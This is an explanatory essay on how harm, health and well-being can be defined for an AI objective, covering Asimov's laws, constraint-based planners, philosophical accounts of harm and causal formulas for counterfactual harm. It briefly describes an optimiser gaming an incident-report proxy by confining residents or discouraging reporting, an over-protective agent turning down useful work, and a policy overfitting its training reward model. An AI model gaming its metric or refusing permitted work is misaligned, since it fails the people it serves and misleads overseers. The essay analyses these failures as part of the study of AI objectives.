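# Defining harm, health and trauma for an AI objective

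## What an AI needs from a definition of harm

Harm is a moral and legal concept, and scholars disagree about how to define it. In ordinary use, the word covers injury, illness, pain, the loss of money or freedom, and much else that is bad for a person. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems commonly tell those systems to avoid or minimise harm, but the instruction has an effect only if the system's training, instructions or scoring determines which events count as harm. Part of the disagreement over definitions concerns health and trauma, because illness and psychological injury are among the most familiar kinds of harm and are themselves hard to define.

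### Origins

Doctors had a rule against doing harm long before engineers did. In *Epidemics* I, a Hippocratic treatise of the late fifth century BC, the physician's aim in dealing with disease is to do good or to do no harm. The familiar wording "first, do no harm" came much later. Longo and Armitage (2025), in *Primum succurrere; first hasten to help*, point out that it does not appear in the Hippocratic Oath and may have spread by word of mouth from the teaching of the Parisian pathologist Auguste François Chomel. An unsigned 1874 notice, *Medical Maxims*, gives Chomel's version, in which the physician should aim first not to do harm and second to try to do good.

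Longo and Armitage, who both treat lymphoma, object to that ranking. They write that the only way to be sure of doing no harm is to do nothing, and that almost every medical intervention carries some risk. One of their examples is MOPP, a drug combination for Hodgkin lymphoma that critics blamed for leukaemia in about 5% of long-term survivors. The drugs harm a survivor who later develops leukaemia if we compare her with a healthy person, but perhaps not if we compare her with how she would have been without them. The maxim doesn't specify which comparison to make.

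The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave robots a similar rule in his 1942 short story "Runaround". Under the First of his Three Laws of Robotics, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires robots to obey human orders and the Third requires them to protect themselves, unless doing so conflicts with a higher law. The First Law is stricter than the medical maxim because it also forbids inaction that lets someone come to harm, such as standing by while a person drowns. The laws do not define "injure" or "harm".

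Half a century later, the computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to turn part of the law into something a program could check. They began with orders that can be carried out harmfully. A robot might fill a pothole but leave its steamroller and an oil slick on the highway, or a program might free disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. Planning software takes a goal and a description of the world and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Weld and Etzioni added a command to it, dont-disturb(C), where C is a condition that a human user writes. A plan satisfies the command if every object that meets C before the plan begins still meets it after each action.

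To protect files, the condition C could be "the file still exists or a copy is on tape". To free space, a planner must then copy an unarchived file to tape before deleting it, or find the space another way. If no safe plan exists, the agent refuses the order. A milder command, restore(C), lets the agent violate C temporarily as long as C is true again by the end. If the user's own goal makes that impossible, the goal takes priority.

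These commands mostly capture a view about responsibility. Since the test compares each later state with W₀, the agent is responsible only for changes it makes. For example, an agent told to keep a user's files private need not protect a file that anybody could read before it started. The user still has to define harm by listing the conditions that it would be bad to break. Weld and Etzioni did not claim otherwise, and they closed by asking whether such constraints are the right way to represent harm at all.

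"Harmless" became a training target for language models, the programs that generate text in chat assistants, at the end of 2021. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the company Anthropic, called an AI "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Its examples of harmlessness included avoiding discriminatory language and politely refusing to help build a bomb, and it added that what counts as harmful varies with people, cultures, time and place. The next year, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described training an assistant towards the same target. The researchers mostly left crowdworkers to interpret it. They invited these workers to provoke a model into harmful replies and, at each step of the conversation, to pick the more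 harmful of two. A second model, the preference model, learned to predict these choices, and its scores became the reward in the assistant's training. Developers have since published long written rules for their models.

### AI objectives, optimisers and proxies

An AI objective is the quantity or instruction that developers train or tell a system to satisfy, such as the preference model's score in Bai and colleagues' experiment. An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that score best on its objective. Some programs pursue a goal without optimising. Weld and Etzioni designed their planner to stop at any plan that reaches the goal and meets the constraints, partly because a search for the best plan may have to examine every possible plan. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters.

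Suppose a care home installs an AI assistant to answer residents' call buttons, plan staff rounds and help carers with forms. The manager tells it to prevent harm to residents. A computer can't measure harm directly, so the supplier scores the assistant each month on incident reports, the forms carers complete after a fall or a wrong dose of medicine. Fewer reports mean a higher score. The AI's objective is now to reduce the number of reports. That number is a proxy for injuries, which are only part of what the manager meant by harm.

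An AI can lower the count of incident reports by reminding a carer to fix a loose rug. It can also lower it by advising unsteady residents to stay in their chairs, where they lose muscle and company, or by adding a page of questions to the form, until tired carers stop filling it in. An optimiser ranks these measures only by their effect on the count, so it can choose the worst of them even when the software has no fault. The count also misses a resident who spends a year in loneliness, because loneliness generates no report.

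### Four demands on a definition

A definition of harm that could replace the incident count would have to do four things, and the early attempts show how hard each is.

A definition of harm would have to cover cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose a resident with dementia asks the assistant when her husband, who died years ago, is coming to visit. Telling her the truth may distress her anew every evening, but a comforting lie would deceive her. Incident forms have no category for this. Lists of forbidden events generally leave such gaps. For example, an agent under the file-protecting constraint above could still post a user's private letters in public, because the files would stay on the disk. Bai and colleagues' method handles unforeseen cases better because its preference model can score any reply, but the score may not be sensible.

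The system must also be able to compute whether something is harmful from data it can get. Weld and Etzioni rejected a scheme in which the agent proves an action harmless before taking it, because it was computationally intractable. Their test for dont-disturb is less general but fast, because it assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state of the world, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has a predictable effect. None of these assumptions holds in a care home. The assistant there has call logs and medication records but no direct access to a resident's pain. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm as being worse off than one would otherwise have been. Under that definition, even perfect records of what happened are not enough without a model of what causes what.

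Optimising against a definition of harm can also make it less reliable. A count of incident reports may track injuries well enough until someone is rewarded for lowering it. Bai and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their own system. They split their comparison data in half, trained a separate preference model on each half, then trained an assistant against one model and graded it with the other. The two models' scores agreed fairly well up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the model used in training gave the higher average score, so some of the apparent improvement was particular to that model. The check is limited because both models learned from the same kind of human choices, so a mistake that the crowdworkers shared would have raised both scores.

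Finally, the definition has to keep the same meaning over time. If the home's carers start reporting sharp words as well as falls, the number of reports rises even though nothing in the residents' lives has changed, and the assistant's score for this year can't be compared with last year's. Askell and colleagues remark that harmfulness depends on time and place. This applies to crowdworkers' judgments too, so a preference model trained on their choices from one year will keep scoring harm by that year's standards.

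These demands conflict. A closed list of injuries, each with a test a nurse can carry out, is easy to compute and changes little in meaning over time, but it is useless for the woman who asks after her husband. An open phrase such as "whatever a sensible person would call harmful" covers her case and every other, but its meaning changes whenever sensible people change their minds.

### Three meanings of "objective"

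It is natural to want an objective measure of harm, but "objective" has several meanings in the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists faithfulness to facts, absence of value commitments, freedom from personal bias, and a footing in the practices of a scientific community. Three properties of a measure for an AI objective need separate names. A measure is value-free if facts alone define it, with no judgement about what is good or bad. It is report-independent if one can take it without asking the affected person what she feels or thinks. It is procedurally agreed if a public procedure fixes it and different people can apply that procedure with the same result, even if values went into the measure.

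The temperature of a resident's room, read from a thermometer, is value-free, report-independent and procedurally agreed. How warm the room feels to her is also value-free, since it is a fact about her experience and implies no praise or blame, but it is not report-independent, because somebody has to ask her. A carer's impression from the doorway that a resident looks neglected is report-independent but not value-free, because "neglected" contains a judgement about the care she is owed. It is not procedurally agreed either, because another carer may disagree. A life-satisfaction questionnaire with fixed wording and scoring is procedurally agreed, but it depends entirely on the resident's answers, and anyone who uses it to measure how well her life is going has made a value judgement that satisfaction is what counts.

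Values of this sort appear throughout the sciences of health and well-being. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it makes an empirical claim about causes or correlations and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. One of her examples is "Living in East Saint Louis harms health." She argues that such claims belong in science, subject to three rules: researchers should make the value assumptions in their methods explicit, check whether those assumptions hold up under disagreement about values, and consult the relevant parties. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a shorter statement of the view on The Brains Blog, she adds that the field's legitimacy does not depend on finding the true theory of well-being.

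Her standard requires more than repeatability. Without speaking to any residents, the care home's supplier could write a scoring manual that every auditor applies identically. The auditors would agree because they followed the same procedure, but the manual would break her rule about consultation.

Writers can mean different properties by "objective". Askell and colleagues call honesty "more objective" than helpfulness and harmlessness, and infer that more of the training for honesty could be done without human input. That inference depends on whether a machine can check the answer without people's judgements, which is close to report-independence and has little to do with freedom from values. The four demands do not require a value-free definition either. An optimiser can use a value-laden measure as readily as a thermometer reading if someone has fixed the values in advance. If those values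 later shift, it will be harder to keep the measure's meaning constant.

### Harming, being harmed and well-being

The word "harm" also covers both an act by an agent and the state of a person who has been harmed. A resident who has a stroke and breaks her hip is in a harmed state although nobody harmed her. The difference matters when writing instructions for an AI. "Do not harm residents" concerns only the assistant's own acts, so an assistant that is switched off fully complies. "Minimise harm to residents" concerns their condition, whatever the cause, and could justify putting a camera in every bedroom.

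Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm, and the second prohibition is much harder to make precise. Richens and colleagues discuss a later variant, which forbids robots to allow humanity to come to harm, and ask whether this refers to causing harm by inaction or only to failing to benefit. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb covers only the agent's own actions. They considered extending it to an agent that also stops people from harming themselves; a message asking whether you really want to delete all your files is a primitive example. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying, and thought that an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

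Askell and colleagues noted that if every failure to serve a person's interests counts as harm, "helpful" and "harmless" become the same criterion. They kept the criteria separate for practical reasons, because they found it easier to distinguish active harm from a withheld benefit than to define them as the same thing.

Under either reading, harm has something to do with well-being, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* names hedonism, eudaimonism and objective-list theories among the traditional philosophical theories. Hedonism places well-being in pleasure, eudaimonism in living and functioning well as a human being, and objective-list theories in goods such as friendship that benefit people whether or not they enjoy them. According to Alexandrova, psychologists treat well-being as a favourable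 balance of emotions, satisfaction with life, or flourishing, and rely largely on self-reports.

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for someone. Richens and colleagues base the numbers on the person's own preferences; in their simplest case, a patient who cares only about survival has a utility of 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. People sometimes prefer what is bad for them, so utilities of this kind need not match well-being. However the numbers are chosen, an optimiser weights each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results to get an expected utility. Suppose that a walk in the garden is worth 10 to a resident, a walk that ends in a fall −100, and a safe afternoon in her chair 0, and that she falls on one walk in fifty. The expected utility of the walk is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8, so she does better to go out. A score built on incident reports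 omits the pleasure of the garden, so the 10 becomes 0, the walk's expected utility falls to −2, and an optimiser using that score would keep her in the chair.

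## Harm as being made worse off

Richens and colleagues used a definition of harm from moral philosophy, usually called the counterfactual comparative account. In its standard form, an event (such as an act, an illness or a falling rock) harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. Carlson (2018) pairs this with a definition of benefit, on which an event benefits a person if and only if she would have been worse off without it.

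*Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom* (Hanna, 2015) states the comparison in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. Among the worlds where the event does not happen, we take the one most like the actual world and ask whether the person is better off there. Suppose a nurse gives a care-home resident the wrong drug, and the resident spends a week in bed. In the most similar world without the mistake, the nurse presumably gives the right drug and the resident has an ordinary week. A world where the resident also wins the lottery is less like the actual one, so we don't use it for the comparison.

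"Better off" can mean better off on the whole or better off in some respect. A drug might cure the paralysis in a patient's left hand but paralyse her right little finger. She is better off on the whole for taking it, so it does her no overall harm. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, uses the second reading and thinks that such a drug plainly harms her as well as benefiting her. Philosophers call this pro tanto harm. Both readings compare the MOPP survivor with how she would have been without the drugs, which settles the question that the medical maxim left open. If lymphoma would have killed her, the treatment did her no overall harm, although the leukaemia is a pro tanto harm.

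This comparison explains how someone can harm a mouse, an unconscious patient or himself, since it doesn't require a victim who objects. It doesn't depend on wrongdoing either, so a boulder that falls on a walker harms him as much as it would if an enemy had pushed it. It also explains why death is usually bad for the person who dies, even though the dead feel no pain. A woman who dies at thirty has had less good in her life than she would have had by living to eighty. Because the account contains no list of injuries, it applies to cases that nobody foresaw.

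### The heart attack, the golf clubs and the daughter

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) repeats an example that the philosopher Ben Bradley uses to illustrate the best-known objection to the counterfactual account. Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body and would have killed him if he had still been alive. Without the heart attack he would have lived only a millisecond longer, so on the counterfactual account it did him almost no harm. The cannonball did him none, because he was already dead. The account therefore implies that neither event did him significant harm, even though he lost decades of life.

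Philosophers call it pre-emption when one cause acts before another that would have done the same damage. In Rabenberg's version, Jim breaks a man's arm, but if he had not, Joe would have torn it off at the same moment. The counterfactual account implies that Jim did not harm the man. With the matching definition of benefit, it even implies that Jim benefited him.

Neil Feit, who defends the account, replies that several events can harm a person together even if none of them does so alone. Batman would have been better off if neither the heart attack nor the cannonball strike had occurred, so together they harmed him. This accounts for Batman's loss, but it counts the cannonball as part of what harmed him even though he was already dead when it hit. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, Uppsala philosophers who have written many of the recent criticisms, argue in *Plural harm* that Feit's proposal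 is fatally flawed and doubt that any appeal to joint harm will solve the problem.

Daniel Immerman suggests comparing the victim's situation with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to them. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman is worse off than if he had been left alone, which seems the right result. It is harder to see how this comparison helps with the heart attack, because the cannonball would still have been on its way. Johansson and Risberg (2025) reject the proposal in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*. Beckers and colleagues instead use a formal model of causation, in which the heart attack causes the death even though something else would otherwise have caused it.

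Bradley's other well-known case concerns failure to benefit. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, because merely failing to benefit someone is not harming them. Askell and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to separate "harmless" from "helpful".

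Hanna accepts the implication and argues for it. The Joker harms Robin by preventing him from getting the clubs, and he does this only by changing Batman's mind. If the change of mind doesn't harm Robin, then the Joker doesn't harm him either. So the change of mind harms Robin, though only a little. Hanna suspects that people resist this because they tend to call an act harmful only when they think it wrong. Anyone who still denies that the Joker harms Robin could require a minimum loss before calling an event harmful. Losing a set of golf clubs might then not count as harm, but Batman's change of mind would still be harmful if he had been about to give Robin a fortune.

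Justin Klocksiem answers five objections to the account in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012). According to Hanna, he answers this one by saying that our judgement depends on how close the world in which Robin gets the clubs is to the actual one. If Batman changed his mind out of selfishness, he would probably have kept the clubs anyway, so keeping them left Robin no worse off. Hanna points out that this answer fails if only the Joker's persuasion stopped Batman. Klocksiem later proposed separating whether there is a harm from whether an agent has done harm, so that Robin could suffer a harm that Batman did not do. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for that approach in *Doing Harm*.

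The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous, raises a different difficulty. Suppose a doctor advises a woman to wait two months before conceiving, until an infection has cleared. She doesn't wait, and her daughter is born with a condition that makes her joints ache for life. The decision seems to have harmed the daughter. But if the woman had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. The daughter, whose life is well worth living, would never have existed, so it is hard to say that the decision made her worse off.

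One response is that the decision harmed nobody and that any objection to it must have another basis, such as the better life another child would have had. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, think we may have to suspend judgement. Their example is a child whose creator's act gave him both a good life overall and the disease that kills him at ten. They think we may also have to suspend judgement about the golf clubs, over which Feit and Hanna disagree with Bradley. The heart attack is harder to leave undecided, because almost nobody doubts that it harmed Batman.

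### Rival accounts

One alternative, often called the historical or temporal account, is to compare a person with her own earlier state. On this account, Batman has not harmed Robin, because Robin has as many golf clubs as he had before. Jim has harmed the man whose arm he broke, whatever Joe was planning. Batman's heart attack is less simple, because the comparison works only if being dead is a lower level of well-being than being alive, and many philosophers hold that the dead have no level of well-being. The daughter has no earlier state, so the account cannot explain how the decision to conceive harmed her.

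Comparison with the past also misses harm to people who would otherwise have improved. Johansson and Risberg describe a mother who gives her recovering son a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. The son is no worse off than before, but she has clearly harmed him. Rabenberg reaches the same conclusion about a man whose cold lasts an extra day because someone turned up the heating. Rabenberg keeps the temporal account for actual declines and adds that preventing a benefit also harms a person if it leaves her badly off in the relevant respect. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) defends the temporal comparison against its supposed counterexamples and makes it one part of a combined account.

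Seana Shiffrin defines harm without comparison, as a condition that clashes substantially with a person's will or is severely cut off from it. Elizabeth Harman holds that an act harms someone if it causes her to be in a bad state. Either view can explain the daughter's case, because aching joints are a bad state and she would surely rather be without them, whatever the alternative to her existence. The golf clubs case is not a problem for them either, since having no golf clubs is not a bad state.

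Non-comparative accounts do much worse with death. If being dead is not a bad state, they imply that a heart attack harms Batman only through the pain it causes, and that a painless killing may harm nobody. They also miss losses that leave a person comfortable. Rabenberg argues that a brain injury that reduces a genius to average intelligence harms her, even if it does not leave her in a bad state. In another of his examples, a wizard replaces a patient's torn-off arm with a new one that aches when she lifts it. Non-comparative accounts imply that the wizard harmed her because he put her in a bad state, although he helped her. Gardner (2014) also rejects the non-comparative account, but argues that doing so does not rule out a harm-based answer to the non-identity problem.

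Matthew Hanser takes harm to be an event that happens to a person. The basic kind is the loss of a "basic good" such as sight or intelligence. Other kinds involve prevention, such as when something stops a person from gaining a basic good. Hanser regards death as the loss of a person's vital powers, so the heart attack harms Batman whether or not a cannonball is coming. Rabenberg objects that a person can lose something only if they survive to be without it. On Hanser's account, Batman does not harm Robin, because golf clubs are probably not a basic good. The daughter never had healthy joints to lose, and the decision did not stop her from getting them, so the account gives no obvious way to say that the decision harmed her.

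Rabenberg objects to the prevention clause by imagining a dying patient with a paralysed little finger, who can take one of two pills. One cures her but leaves a slight pain when she wiggles the finger, while the other leaves her paraplegic with a perfect little finger. She gains some use of the finger either way. If she takes the cure, she misses out on a painless finger, so Hanser's account implies that she suffers a harm, which Rabenberg thinks is simply wrong.

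The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm in *Harm to Others* (1984) as a setback to an interest. A person has an interest in whatever she stands to gain or lose by, such as her health, income or freedom. In criminal law, Feinberg also required the setback to be a wrong, meaning a violation of the victim's rights. Batman therefore doesn't harm Robin in the legal sense if Robin has no right to the clubs. This requirement doesn't resolve the other two cases, because Feinberg judged a setback by how the interest would otherwise have fared. Rabenberg therefore describes him as defending an influential version of the counterfactual view.

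### Bradley's case for replacing the concept

Bradley presented his cases in a 2012 paper, "Doing Away with Harm", and concluded that harm should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

1. A good account of harm must fit the clear cases, identify what all harms have in common, and apply to different kinds of being. It must show why harm matters to the person harmed and to morality. It must not presuppose that harming is wrong or that a particular theory of well-being is true.
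2. The counterfactual comparative account does not fit the clear cases, because of pre-emption and failure to benefit.
3. No other account does well enough to replace it.
4. The best explanation for these failures is that the notion of harm is a jumble of different ideas.
5. Moral theory should not rely on a notion of that sort.

Therefore philosophers should replace harm with better-behaved notions.

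Rabenberg accepts most of the conditions in premise 1, but as guidelines that an account of harm may sometimes depart from. Hanna adds that we shouldn't expect a definition of harm to explain by itself how much each harm matters. We may need theories of well-being, desert and rights for that.

Klocksiem, Feit and Hanna all reject premise 2, and their replies on the golf clubs are fairly persuasive. But the counterfactual account has other problems. Johansson and Risberg discuss an example of Carlson's in which Batman can press one of four buttons. The first would leave him very well off, the second slightly less so, the third very badly off and the fourth worse still. If he presses the second, he would otherwise have pressed the first, and if he presses the third, he would otherwise have pressed the fourth. On the counterfactual account, pressing the second button harms him and pressing the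 third does not. A system instructed to avoid harm in this sense would reject the second button and allow the third.

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2021) argue in *Well-Being Counterfactualist Accounts of Harm and Benefit* that a person's levels of well-being with and without an event do not always settle whether the event harms her. They conclude that every account that relies on those levels alone will fail. Feit has defended the counterfactual account by giving harm a smaller role in moral reasoning. Anna Folland argues in *Feit on the normative importance of harm* that this defence fails.

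The comparison may also have no definite answer. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes involve chance, as our best theories suggest, there may be no fact about how well someone would have fared without an event. The same event could then be anything from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Ignoring untypical possibilities avoids this, but they treat that option as problematic too. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a paper in which Adam Wingårdh goes further. He claims that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that the victim would not have been. If he is right, the counterfactual account has a problem even without the cannonball and golf club examples.

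Johansson and Risberg reject premise 3. They propose that for an event to harm someone is for it to adversely affect her well-being. The heart attack adversely affected Batman, whatever the cannonball would have done. It is unclear whether Batman's decision about the clubs adversely affected Robin, so they say it is also unclear whether it harmed him. This is hard to fault as a description of what people mean by "harm". However, they offer no analysis of "adversely affect", so anyone who has to program a test for harm is left with much the same problem.

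The combined accounts also count against premise 3, but they offer some support for premise 4. Rabenberg needs one condition for declines and another for prevented benefits, and the more such conditions an account has, the more harm looks like a collection of different things. Premise 5 seems the weakest step, because many useful concepts have several parts and unclear borders, and a concept can be useful in moral argument even if no single formula captures it. A doctor can recognise a broken arm as a harm without deciding what to say about Robin. Folland (2025), in *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm*, examines the case against the concept, including Bradley's argument, and finds it unconvincing.

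### What "worse off" means

Even a perfect account of the comparison would leave open which of two lives is better for the person who lives it. Bradley wants an account of harm to be neutral between theories of well-being, and the counterfactual account is, but anyone who applies it to a real case has to rely on some theory of well-being. For example, one of Hanna's suggestions for the golf clubs case is to adopt a theory on which the clubs make no difference to Robin's well-being. Robin is then not harmed, even though the definition of harm is the same.

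Under hedonism, only pleasure and pain matter, while objective lists usually include knowledge, health and friendship. Under a third theory, preference satisfaction, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants.

Ines has an incurable cancer and about a year to live, but her doctor tells her that the scan was clear. She feels well for most of the year, spends it happily in her garden, and never finds out. If he had told her the truth, she would have been frightened for months, but she would also have made peace with her brother, which she had always meant to do before she died. The lie doesn't change the illness or how long it lasts, so the question is whether the lie harmed her.

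On hedonism, the answer depends on how Ines would have felt without the lie. If the fear would have outweighed whatever pleasure the reunion brought, the lie gave her a better year and so benefited her, even though her happiness rested on a false belief. A hedonist can still object to the lie on other grounds, such as the damage to patients' trust in doctors.

A preference theorist asks what Ines wanted. She wanted to know the truth about her health and to reconcile with her brother. She got neither, although she believed she knew the truth. If those preferences mattered more to her than a year without fear, the lie harmed her. The same lie might not have harmed a patient who had asked her doctor never to give her bad news. Preference theorists also disagree about which wishes count. Some go by what a person actually wants, and others by what she would want if she knew the facts, which here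 are the facts the doctor withheld.

On an objective-list theory, the lie harmed Ines in at least three respects, because it deprived her of knowledge, a relationship and some control over her last year. Most lists also include pleasure, which the lie gave her. Whether it harmed her overall depends on the weight of each good, which a list alone doesn't specify.

The theories also disagree about why health is good for us. Rabenberg attributes to Bradley the hedonist view that bodily health is good for us only because it gives us pleasant experiences. Rabenberg objects that someone who badly damages an unconscious person's health makes her worse off, even though she feels nothing. A hedonist would have to reply that the damage harms her only if it later deprives her of pleasure or causes her pain. On Rabenberg's view, Ines's cancer was already harming her in the months when she felt well, whereas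 on the hedonist view any harm it did her then came only from shortening her life.

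## Causal formulas for harm

To apply the counterfactual account, a computer needs a model of what causes what. Richens et al. and Beckers et al. both use a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each part of a situation depends on the others.

Such a model contains two kinds of variable. The model's equations determine the values of endogenous variables, such as whether a patient recovers. Exogenous variables represent influences whose causes are left out of the model, such as the patient's genes. One equation might be that an untreated patient recovers if and only if she is naturally robust. If we know the exogenous values, we can use the equations to calculate the endogenous ones. If we know only the probabilities of the exogenous values, we can calculate the probability of each outcome.

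Suppose a patient took a drug and died, and we want to know whether she would have lived without it. We first use what happened to her to work out which exogenous values she could have had and how probable each one is. We then make an intervention, which means replacing the equation for her treatment with the value "none" and leaving the other equations alone. Finally, we recalculate the outcome.

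### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the idea with two imaginary treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments result in 80% of patients surviving. Richens and colleagues say doctors still favour treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

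Their model has three independent exogenous variables. Half of patients are robust and recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust, so she would also have died without treatment. A patient on treatment 2 dies if she is allergic, and half of allergic patients are robust. So 10% of patients on treatment 2 (0.5 × 0.2) die but would have recovered without it.

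Counterfactual harm is a general formula for this quantity. Let a be the action that the agent took, x the context (such as the patient's medical history), y the outcome, and U the utility function of the person affected. Let ā be the default action, which here is to give no treatment. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default could have produced, and P is the probability that it would have produced that outcome, given what actually happened. Because of the "max", only outcomes in which the person would have been better off add to the harm. An action's expected harm, before anyone takes it, is the average of h over the outcomes the action might have. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

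Expected benefit has a matching formula that counts the possibilities in which the person would have been worse off. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. The difference is 0.3 for both, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them.

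### Harm-penalised utility

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues replace the utility function with a harm-penalised utility, V = U − λh, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. An agent with a λ of 0 maximises expected utility. With a higher λ, it accepts one more unit of expected harm only if it gets at least 1 + λ more units of expected benefit. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Giving no treatment scores 0.5 at any λ, so an agent with a λ above 3 would rather leave a patient untreated than give her treatment 2.

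Penalising harm differs from penalising risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever happens, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, never makes the $10 trade, however risk-averse it is. If its aversion is strong enough, it cancels the investment, because its objective penalises market swings that would have happened without it.

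A harm-averse assistant never reduces Alice's expected return, but it isn't necessarily cautious. With the paper's figures, it multiplies her investment by 20 unless λ is at least about 12, so a $100 loss would become a $2,000 loss. The formula uses λ to represent aversion to harm, but someone still has to decide how strong that aversion should be.

### Objectives that score outcomes alone

Giving a death after treatment 2 a lower score than a death after treatment 1 is a simpler way to get the same caution. This can work in one environment, but Richens and colleagues prove that it cannot work in all of them. Their theorem applies to what they call factual objectives, which depend only on the context, the action and the outcome. Expected utility is one example. Another is a reward learned from people's feedback, such as the preference-model scores that Bai and colleagues used to train their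 assistant.

They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. They prove that for every factual objective, there is some change in the environment after which an agent can maximise the objective by taking a strictly harmful action. This is true even if the agent is retrained in the new environment.

The theorem assumes that the agent has at least two actions besides the default, and that the best outcome of each of these three actions is better than the worst outcome of any other. This excludes a patient who would rather die with treatment than live without it. The theorem also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the agent's choice and the outcome. The change in the environment affects only how outcomes depend on actions.

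An example with two hospitals shows how the proof works. At both, half of patients survive untreated, and 80% survive with either treatment A or treatment B. At the first hospital, A kills no one who would have survived untreated, while B kills 10% of all patients this way. At the second, A kills 20% this way and B still kills 10%. Survival rates are the same at both hospitals, so a factual objective gives each treatment the same score at both. If A scores higher than B, the agent does needless harm at the second hospital, and if B scores higher, it does needless harm at the first. If they tie, the agent may choose the more harmful treatment at either hospital.

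An agent that maximises harm-penalised utility with a positive λ avoids this problem in every environment, provided that it has the right causal model. The theorem shows that a dangerous change exists for each objective, not that such changes are common. The proof also has a gap. In it, the agent must choose between options other than simply taking the default, so the proof doesn't rule out an objective that always gives the default the highest score. Such an objective is never strictly harmful, because the default has zero harm by definition, but an agent that followed it would never treat anyone.

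### The dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, taken from a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's score on a standard scale of psychotic symptoms will improve at a given daily dose, and it allows the drug's effect to vary between patients. Utility was the improvement in symptoms, and the default was a dose of zero.

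The dose with the highest expected improvement is 19.3 mg a day. At a harm aversion of 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. The last few milligrams add little improvement but a lot of harm, so a dose below 19.3 mg can halve expected harm while giving up 0.2% of the drug's effect, or cut it by 90% while giving up 2%.

These percentages make the effect sound larger than it is. With the paper's formula and parameters, expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an expected improvement of about 10 points, which is why it takes such a high harm aversion to change the dose by 2 mg. The utility function also leaves out side effects, so "harm" here means only that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. The example shows that the calculation is practical for a simple model, but it is poor evidence about how much aripiprazole patients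 should take.

The same model illustrates the theorem. A risk-averse objective also selects a lower dose, so it looks like a simple way to reduce harm, but whether it does depends on the environment. Richens and colleagues imagine a change after which symptoms vary widely in untreated patients and less in patients on higher doses. In that environment, the risk-averse objective selects a dose that does more harm than the dose with the highest expected improvement.

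### A default utility

Beckers and colleagues wanted a definition that regulators could use. They noted that the proposal for the European Union's AI Act referred to harm more than 25 times, and that stakeholders had told the European Commission it was important to define the term.

Their definition relies on a theory of causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. The simplest test of causation is the but-for test, on which an event causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened but for the event. Pre-emption defeats this test, just as it defeats the counterfactual account of harm. Halpern's version lets us hold some of the other variables at the values they actually had while we change the event. If the outcome changes under any such choice, the event caused it. (A further condition keeps irrelevant details out of the cause.)

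Beckers and colleagues add a default utility, d, which is a level of well-being rather than an action. Suppose that an event x occurred and led to the outcome o. The event harmed a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: The utility of o is lower than d.
- H2: There is an alternative event x′ and a better outcome o′ such that x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

It strictly harmed the person if it also meets a third:

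- H3: The utility of o is no higher than that of the outcome that x′ would have led to if we had held nothing fixed.

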